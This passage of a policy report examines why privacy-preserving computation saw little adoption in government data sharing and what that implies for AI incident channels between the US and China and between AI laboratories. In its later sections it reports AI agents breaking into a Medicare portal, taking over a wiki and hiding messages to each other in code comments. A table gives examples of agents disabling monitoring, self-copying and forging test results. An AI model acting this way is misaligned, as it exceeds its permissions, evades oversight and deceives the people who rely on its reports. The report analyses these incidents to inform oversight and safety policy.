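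The Census Bureau could guard against these attacks by securing the building and the whole computer. But if it could do that, it could also hold the data in the ordinary way, so JASON saw no clear advantage in enclaves over a trusted custodian. JASON expected better designs but did not think they would be widely available within five years, a period that ended in November 2025. Large cloud companies were already offering enclaves in 2020, so these doubts did not stop commercial use.

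### When sending an unreadable number counts as sharing

In the first example of secret sharing, navy A sent navy B the number 18. B could learn nothing about A's count from this share alone. But if a rule forbids A to send the record "or any part of it, in any form", a careful lawyer may well decide that the rule covers the share, because it helps to reconstruct the count. RAND found in 2014 that laws against exchanging data made no exception for encrypted data, and the European dispute over hashed filters concerned a similar point.

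In one well-documented case from American statistics, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates gross domestic product, wanted to show how income divides between small and large businesses. It needed tax returns from businesses of every kind, but the law lets it see only those of corporations, while the Census Bureau may see them all. A protocol could match the returns with a register of businesses, add up the incomes for each size of business and reveal only the totals. JASON judged the task, which involved matching about 6 million businesses' identification numbers, well within the capability of multiparty computation.

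The agencies would still have to negotiate, since they must agree that each new statistic from tax data reveals nothing sensitive and serves a purpose the law allows. JASON thought a protocol might make these talks easier but could not settle them, because someone must still judge whether the project has the benefit the statute requires. JASON also noted that the Census Bureau already held all the necessary data and could do the whole calculation on its own computers. Because the bureau held the data lawfully, a protocol would mainly have protected it from the bureau's own staff and their mistakes.

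Archiving raises a further legal problem, because the Census Bureau has to preserve the data behind its surveys. If it archives only its own shares, it will need the other parties' help to restore the data, perhaps decades later. Archiving the combined data instead would give up the protection the protocol was meant to provide.

Some researchers are trying to design around such rules. A project at the University of Pennsylvania, funded by the National Science Foundation, is developing a form of multiparty computation for cases where regulations forbid sharing data even when encrypted. The team also plans software that would check whether a study is legal, using descriptions of the regulations, datasets and study aims that users write in formal languages. This could work for a rule that only certain agencies may receive corporate tax returns, but deciding whether a study benefits the Census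 Bureau seems much harder to automate.

Lawmakers could remove the legal doubt directly. According to Federal Computer Week, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills in November 2018 to encourage the use of multiparty computation to show students how much graduates of a given course earn. Such a law would settle the question for that use, but lawyers would still have to decide it for others.

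### Questions that nobody agreed in advance

An analyst who finds Castillo in an ally's files will next want to know who travelled on the same flights, then to read interview notes, then to see a photograph. With a multiparty protocol, the parties would have to agree on each question beforehand, and somebody would have to review what its output could reveal. Each question depends on the last answer, so if a review takes a week, three follow-up questions take three weeks.

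The mathematics makes these systems more rigid, because a protocol cannot choose its next step based on data it must keep hidden. JASON adds that the parties can use each operation in a garbled circuit only once, since a second use would leak information, so useful programs may need many billions of operations. This is tolerable for adding up columns of figures but still a severe limit for reading reports or recognising faces. Even the encrypted chatbot Bel-0 accepts only about 100 words.

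Analysts also want to look at the data before they rely on them. Suppose a company reports its sales in dollars on a form that asks for thousands of dollars. A Census Bureau employee would notice that reported sales had risen a thousandfold and correct the entry. When the computation runs on encrypted data, analysts can't see the entry. The designers could add a rule that rejects any figure more than ten times last year's, but a rejection would tell the other parties that the company's reported sales had risen more than tenfold.

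The DataHub team, which included the health and policy researchers who wanted the results, ran into these difficulties. Its first set of financial data lacked variables needed to follow people over time. The team discovered this only by running exploratory scripts by hand, because its contract did not cover private exploration of the data. To write the programs that would prepare the data, the lead researcher needed to know their structure, but could not legally find out without a signed agreement. The team also had to clean the data before matching them, because protocols that tolerate spelling mistakes require orders of magnitude more computing resources than those that find exact matches.

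These problems help explain why analysts did not adopt a general tool like Jana. They matter much less for the tool that finds clashes between exercise plans, because it always runs the same query on two lists in an agreed format, so they do not explain why no navy is known to have adopted it.

### Four months to get invented data

The DataHub study is useful because it avoided most of the other obstacles. The team had money, mature software and experienced cryptographers. It used only synthetic data, invented records that imitate the statistics of real ones, so no real person's secrets were at risk.

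The team expected little trouble getting the first dataset, which J.P. Morgan Chase listed publicly. But the bank's terms restricted passing the data on to others, and the project involved several organisations. The bank's data governance staff declined to clarify the terms, and after about three months the team still had no approval. It obtained synthetic data from a large US bank in January 2026, about four months into the project, when someone inside that bank argued for its request.

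The Department of Veterans Affairs was more willing because it could see what veterans might gain. The team had sent it a one-page summary in the department's own vocabulary, and a veterans' research institute was a paid member of the project. A reorganisation inside the department still delayed the data. Lawyers, including the department's, said that ten or eleven months was too short to draft and agree on a new kind of contract for privacy technology, so the team concentrated on getting ordinary data agreements signed.

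The team concluded that the technology makes sharing easier to accept only when technical and administrative arrangements are both in place. Private companies also need a business reason before they will ask their lawyers to spend time on it. One hospital preferred a simpler method based on hashing because it had seen that method used in a citywide study. *A Roadmap for Greater Public Use of Privacy-Sensitive Government Data* (Clifton, Malin and colleagues, 2022) reports similar views from a workshop of mostly federal officials. It describes a "cold start" problem, in which agencies do not know how to begin, and a need for champions who will argue for the technology inside each agency.

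Several more hurdles come after a successful demonstration:

- **Security approval.** Before an agency runs software on its network, an official normally has to accept the risk by signing an authority to operate. The DataHub team did not have time to attempt this. It is not an impossible barrier for a company with a finished product, since Enveil announced in 2018 that its software had passed a formal government-backed security evaluation. But such an evaluation covers the product, and each agency must still approve its own installation.
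- **Ownership.** A research grant pays for a prototype, and someone else has to pay for repairs and updates. Pirk closed when its original developers became unavailable, the Brandeis version of Android stayed on an outdated release, and IARPA asked HECTOR's teams only for research-grade software.
- **Trained staff.** The DataHub study needed linear regression, a standard statistical method that its software could not produce automatically. The team could write it quickly because one member was the main maintainer of the underlying cryptographic software. Few agencies employ such a person, and JASON thought the Census Bureau would eventually need its own developers.

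The shortage of staff may ease. The DataHub team used AI tools to draft cryptographic code, which sped up the work considerably, though its experts still had to correct the results. JASON also pointed out that unskilled programmers with good tools for multiparty computation will probably write something slow but secure, while those using an enclave will probably write something fast that leaks data.

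### Where the methods did enter use

Supporters can point to civilian successes. Varkel counts a 2008 Danish auction of sugar beet contracts as the first real-world application of multiparty computation. Estonian government agencies later used Sharemind to study linked education and tax records. In Boston, employers contributed pay data to a wage survey without showing their figures to one another.

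Google's work with advertisers, which JASON also cites, has the clearest continuing demand. Google knows who saw an advertisement, and a shop knows who bought the product and for how much. Using a protocol, they can compute how many people appear on both lists and how much those people spent in total, without giving each other their customers' names. Both companies want these figures again for the next campaign.

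These cases show that organisations will adopt the methods when conditions suit them. The parties agreed on a narrow question, wanted totals or prices rather than names, worked under laws that a court could enforce, and each had a strong reason to take part. Intelligence sharing between states seldom meets all these conditions, partly because analysts usually want names.

Cautious data owners may object to releasing even totals. The DataHub team expects that organisations that insist on multiparty computation before sharing data will often refuse to release exact results too. They would then need differential privacy on top of the protocol, which adds another specialist task and another set of approvals.

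The technology's youth may partly explain its low use, and agencies may also be using it in secret. But the satellite protocol is about ten years old, and secrecy cannot explain low use in county governments and statistical offices.

### Which explanations have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for the explanation that potential users had substitutes. Satellite operators needed the calculation, and from about 2016 they could have used a protocol that was fast enough for individual encounters, but they stayed with their custodian. The Census Bureau's position and the hospital's choice of hashing also support this explanation. However, the operators' custodian had a head start of several years, so habit may explain part of their choice.

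Institutional obstacles also limited regular use. The DataHub team recorded such obstacles as they arose, in a project where neither speed nor real secrets could explain them. The evidence comes from one civilian project and was reported by the people who ran it, but the fate of Pirk suggests that government software for private search faces some of the same problems.

There is good evidence on how law affected statistical agencies, but less on intelligence services, which work under different statutes. The effects of law are also hard to separate from those of caution. Tax investigators in FCInet exchanged filters under existing treaties before scholars had settled the filters' legal status, while the DataHub team lost months over a bank's terms of use for invented data.

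The poor fit with analysts' work ranks fourth among the possible reasons. The technical limits are certain, but little public evidence shows that they kept agencies from adopting the systems.

RAND argues that only partners who moderately trust each other need the technology. This is consistent with all of the above, but it is hard to rank against the other explanations because nobody has measured how much the possible partners trust each other.

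Slow computation is the most measured explanation but the weakest general one, because systems that were already fast enough entered regular use no more often than slow ones. Slowness did keep fully homomorphic encryption out of nearly all practical work for a decade, and it still rules out large joins on secret-shared data. But faster chips alone would probably not have brought these systems into use.

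## What the record implies for sharing AI incidents between rivals

An AI incident channel lets rival states or companies tell each other about dangerous failures of their AI systems. Many of the failures that came to light in 2026 involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and sometimes go far beyond what anyone asked. Much like the two navies, each rival would like to hear about the other's accidents, but describing its own could help a competitor.

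### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The next month, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) proposed a direct line for AI emergencies. But according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the administration changed in Washington.

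Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The new dialogue began within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides will also speed up work on military crisis communications.

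The two governments describe the channel in different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, which refers to "SI incidents", and Beijing's, which refers to "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The difference may not matter for a telephone line, but a protocol that compares coded lists would require both sides to give the same incident exactly the same code.

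By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would call for an alert, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a Chinese scholar shares this worry, thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic, and favours narrow steps, including communication about incidents.

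Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that triggers for alerts work only if it is clear what counts as an incident, including a pattern of incidents, and who has which data at each stage. In most cases the company that built the system will know about an incident first, and its government will know only what the company reports.

### What companies disclose

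The European Union already requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two (Fortune, 2026). The United States has no equivalent law. Companies' own promises can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI a score of 25 percent for sharing information with other companies and governments, because xAI says only that it "may" do so.

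A 2026 case shows how easily an AI incident can stay hidden from the public. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had to rebuild deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report from the company but would not say when, according to Fortune.

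OpenAI explained that it had considered the episode similar to others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It added that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and it promised to publish a framework.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by an independent evaluator of AI systems, includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from reports that Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The imbalance probably has more to do with which companies publish details than with whose agents misbehave most. METR notes that public accounts often contain too little detail to interpret with confidence. METR also acts as a custodian on a very small scale, since two further incidents came from companies that shared them anonymously.

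Several proposals would make such sharing routine. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a dedicated centre where AI developers could exchange security information, like those in other industries. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the Department of Homeland Security set one up and include the companies that develop the most advanced models, which the government's existing plan leaves out. *AI Security Priorities* also calls for ways to share incidents without exposing companies' secrets, but a trusted office can carry out all the methods it lists (anonymisation, aggregation and access control) with ordinary software.

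### What a full report on the Medicare breach would contain

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that the breach happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it had no evidence the agent had reached individual patients' records.

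The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The agent may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Emails and text messages described in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) also show delays and worries inside the government.

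*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies three kinds of information that help explain such an incident: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. The table applies them to the Medicare case. The last column is inferred, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for its delay.

| Contents of a full report | Use to the Australian government | What a rival could learn |
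|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Finding the weakness and closing it | How to repeat the break-in elsewhere |
| System documentation | Judging whether it could happen again | What the model can do and how OpenAI trains it |
| Details of tools | Looking for other break-ins by the same route | How OpenAI equips its agents |

Even friendly governments hesitate over this level of detail. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the two countries' AI safety institutes should tell their counterparts in an international network. It says detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies require high trust, because a leak could expose the companies' weaknesses and make their models easier to steal. Less detailed reports might be safe to share.

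A multiparty protocol would not have helped Australia, because it had no secret to contribute. It needed to be told that an agent had entered the portal in June and that someone should check the logs. OpenAI could have sent this by ordinary encrypted email, and the only information it would have revealed from the last column of the table is that one of its models could break into a government website.

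Encrypted computation becomes useful when the answer depends on what both sides know. Suppose someone breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital, and Beijing wants to know whether it was an American company's runaway agent or an American spy. Beijing has a list of the internet addresses the intruder used, and the company has a list of those its agents used. Private set intersection could show whether the lists overlap without exposing the other addresses on either list. A match would suggest an accident, the kind of event LaRoche fears a government could misread. It would not prove one, because an American agency could disguise a deliberate attack as an accident by having its own addresses added to the company's list.

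### Three laboratories compare their failures

AI laboratories might also want to know whether others have seen the same failure. A failure that occurs in two independently built systems probably has a common cause, so a third laboratory should look for it too.

Suppose laboratories A, B and C agree on a catalogue of failures. Each records its failure signatures by entering 1 for every failure it has seen and 0 for the rest. They want to learn only whether at least two of them have seen the same failure. For each failure, let t be the number of laboratories that have seen it.

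| Failure | A | B | C | t | t × (t − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters an outside system during a test | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent switches off its monitoring | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent copies itself to another machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent forges its test results | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody sees this table, because the laboratories split their entries into shares, as the three navies did with their submarine counts. This time they calculate modulo 101.

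1. They add their shares of each row to get shares of t.
2. They multiply t by t − 1 under the protocol. The result is 0 if t is 0 or 1, 2 if two laboratories have seen the failure, and 6 if all three have.
3. They add up these results. The total here is 2. It would be 0 if no failure appeared on two lists.
4. They multiply the total by a secret random number between 1 and 100 and reveal only the product.

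If the random number is 37, the laboratories see 74. Any result other than 0 means "yes". Without the last step, they would see the 2 and learn that exactly one failure had occurred at exactly two laboratories. Because 101 is prime, any total from 1 to 100 is equally likely to produce any result from 1 to 100, so the 74 reveals nothing else. So that nobody knows the random number, each laboratory contributes one of its own and the protocol multiplies the three together.

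With a catalogue of 1,000 failures, the laboratories would need a larger prime, but they could do all the second step's multiplications at once. The whole comparison would take a few exchanges, or less than a second across an ocean. Protection against malicious parties would add to this, partly because the protocol would have to check that every entry is either 0 or 1.

### What the laboratories learn from a yes

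Laboratory B cannot tell from a "yes" whether anyone else's agent has switched off its monitoring, because the match might be between A and C on a different failure. But a laboratory that submits an empty list and gets a "yes" knows that both its rivals have had the same failure.

A short catalogue reveals more. Suppose it contains only one failure, which A has seen, and A thinks B and C each have a 10 percent chance of having seen it too. The chance that at least one of them has is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. After a "yes", A's estimate for B rises to 0.10 / 0.19, or about 53 percent. If the failure is breaking into a well-defended network without human help, A has also learned that a competitor probably has a model that can do this, which may be more valuable between two rival states than the warning.

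A "no" from the protocol can mislead. If C leaves its break-in off its list, the protocol correctly reports that no two lists share a failure, and A concludes that its problem is unique and may stop looking for a common cause.

Laboratory A could also probe with invented entries. If the catalogue has 1,024 failures, A first submits an empty list. A "no" shows that B and C have nothing in common, so any later "yes" must involve one of A's own entries. Next A claims to have seen all 1,024 failures. A "yes" now means that B or C has seen at least one. By claiming half the catalogue, then half of whatever remains, A can identify one such failure in ten more runs. It cannot tell from these runs whether the failure happened at B or C. (If B and C do share a failure, every run returns "yes" and the probing fails.)

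Limits on queries would make this much slower. If each laboratory may claim at most 20 failures and the protocol runs once a month, A would need 52 months to test the whole catalogue. However, an honest laboratory with an urgent problem might have to wait a month for its answer. The three could allow emergency runs, but a laboratory that asked for one would reveal that it had probably just had a serious incident.

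The laboratories could deter invented entries by requiring evidence for each claim, such as a sealed copy of the agent's logs that an inspector opens after a match. But all three would have to trust the inspector with their logs, and an inspector with that trust could compare the lists directly.

### A warning that fits no category

It is also hard to decide how broad a catalogue's entries should be. Before the wiki incident, few people would have thought to list "agents write thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki". A broader entry, such as "agent uses the internet in an unintended way", would cover it, but most laboratories have probably seen something like that, so a match would mean little. With narrow entries, two laboratories might file the same behaviour under different headings and miss the match, as with misspelled names.

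Suppose a laboratory instead writes to the others that its agents have been leaving instructions for one another in the comments of shared code, and that it does not know for how long. The recipients can search their own code the same day, even if the behavior is new to everyone, and they can ask what the comments looked like.

A protocol cannot determine whether such a message is true, how serious it is or what to do about it. A language model could read the message inside an enclave, but its only evidence would be the text. At most, laboratories could use matching to learn when a conversation is worth starting. They would then have to talk in plain language and decide how much to reveal.

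### Which obstacles grow between rivals

Nobody appears to have published a study of how the record of PROCEED, SPAR, Brandeis and HECTOR applies to AI incidents, so the judgments in the table are inferences from that record.

| Obstacle in the earlier programs | Between rival states | Between companies in one country |
|---|---|---|
| Slow computation | Milder, because the lists are short | Milder, for the same reason |
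| A custodian is easier | Milder, because hardly anyone is acceptable to both | Similar, because an evaluator or industry centre can hold the reports |
| False or missing inputs | Worse, because no court can demand the logs | Depends on whether a regulator can demand them |
| The output reveals secrets | Worse, because a match may show a military capability | Worse, because a match may show a commercial one |
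| New questions fit no agreed function | Worse, because incidents keep changing | Worse, for the same reason |
| Legal doubt about encrypted data | Probably worse, because of secrecy laws | Probably milder if a regulator approves the exchange |
| Nobody to run and maintain the system | Worse, because relations may break down | Milder, because the companies employ many programmers |

Speed is no longer an obstacle, as it was in the earlier programs. A processor could compare three unencrypted lists of 1,000 entries in a few millionths of a second. Even at the 100-million-fold slowdown that PROCEED reached for fully homomorphic encryption, the job would take several minutes.

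False and missing inputs are a greater danger here than for most earlier users. In FIU.net, a financial intelligence unit gains little by hiding a suspect from its counterparts. But an AI company may avoid lawsuits, new regulation and embarrassment by leaving out an incident, and its government may prefer not to reveal that a leading laboratory has lost control of an agent. Outsiders exposed the wiki incident because the agents left traces on a public website. They could not have done so if the agents had stayed inside the company's own network.

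Two states would also have to trust the software. Neither would likely install a program written by the other, but each could write its own from a published specification and test whether the two programs work together. Engineers on both sides would then have to keep the programs compatible for years. The fate of the Geneva channel, which required only officials and meetings, suggests that this is a lot to expect.

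Hardware would be a bigger problem if the states wanted to check promises as well as exchange warnings. EconoTimes reported that Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release. Suppose both countries agreed that every new model must pass a test of whether it tries to leave its test environment. A company could place its model in an enclave, the other country could supply the test questions, and the enclave would release only a pass or a fail. The company would not have to hand over its model or see the questions, so it could not train the model on them. But the two countries would first have to agree on whose chip to use, and the company could still release a different model afterwards.

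A zero-knowledge proof doesn't need a trusted chip. But with the OpenSSL proof's slowdown, a test that takes one second on an ordinary processor would take about three years. Proof methods designed for AI models could probably be much faster, but speed would again matter here.

### Two readings of the allied record

One reading is that the record is evidence against using these tools between rivals. Allied officials knew one another, many of their countries' laws were compatible, and DARPA and IARPA paid for the research, yet no coalition is known to use the resulting systems in its everyday work. Rivals would need stronger protection than FIU.net's hashed filters provide and more agreement in advance, and they would start with less goodwill. RAND's argument about the middle band of trust supports this reading, since parties that expect to be cheated do not cooperate, however good the encryption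 is.

On the opposite reading, allies did without encrypted computation because they usually had an easier option. Satellite operators, for example, could give their data to the Space Data Association. Washington and Beijing have no such body that both would trust with their incident reports. If allies declined the technology for this reason, their decision reveals little about whether rivals would use it.

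Rivals may not need much goodwill either. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman says a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University on AI in national security takes place "in a context not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who also see room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite fierce competition and American accusations that China steals AI technology.

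The second reading is persuasive about what rival states need, since they have few alternatives. It is less persuasive for American laboratories, which can report to an evaluator or an industry centre. The first reading is more persuasive about what rivals are likely to achieve, because the institutional problems that delayed even a study with invented data would be worse between the United States and China. A shared interest in avoiding accidents gives each side a reason to listen, but not necessarily to report its own failures.

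This favours starting with a plain message channel, a short list of incidents that require an alert, and named officials to answer alerts. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests similarly limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. If the two governments later wanted to try encrypted matching, the internet addresses used in a break-in would make a better first test than failure signatures. Both sides already write addresses the same way, and the victim's own logs provide a partial check on what the other side enters.
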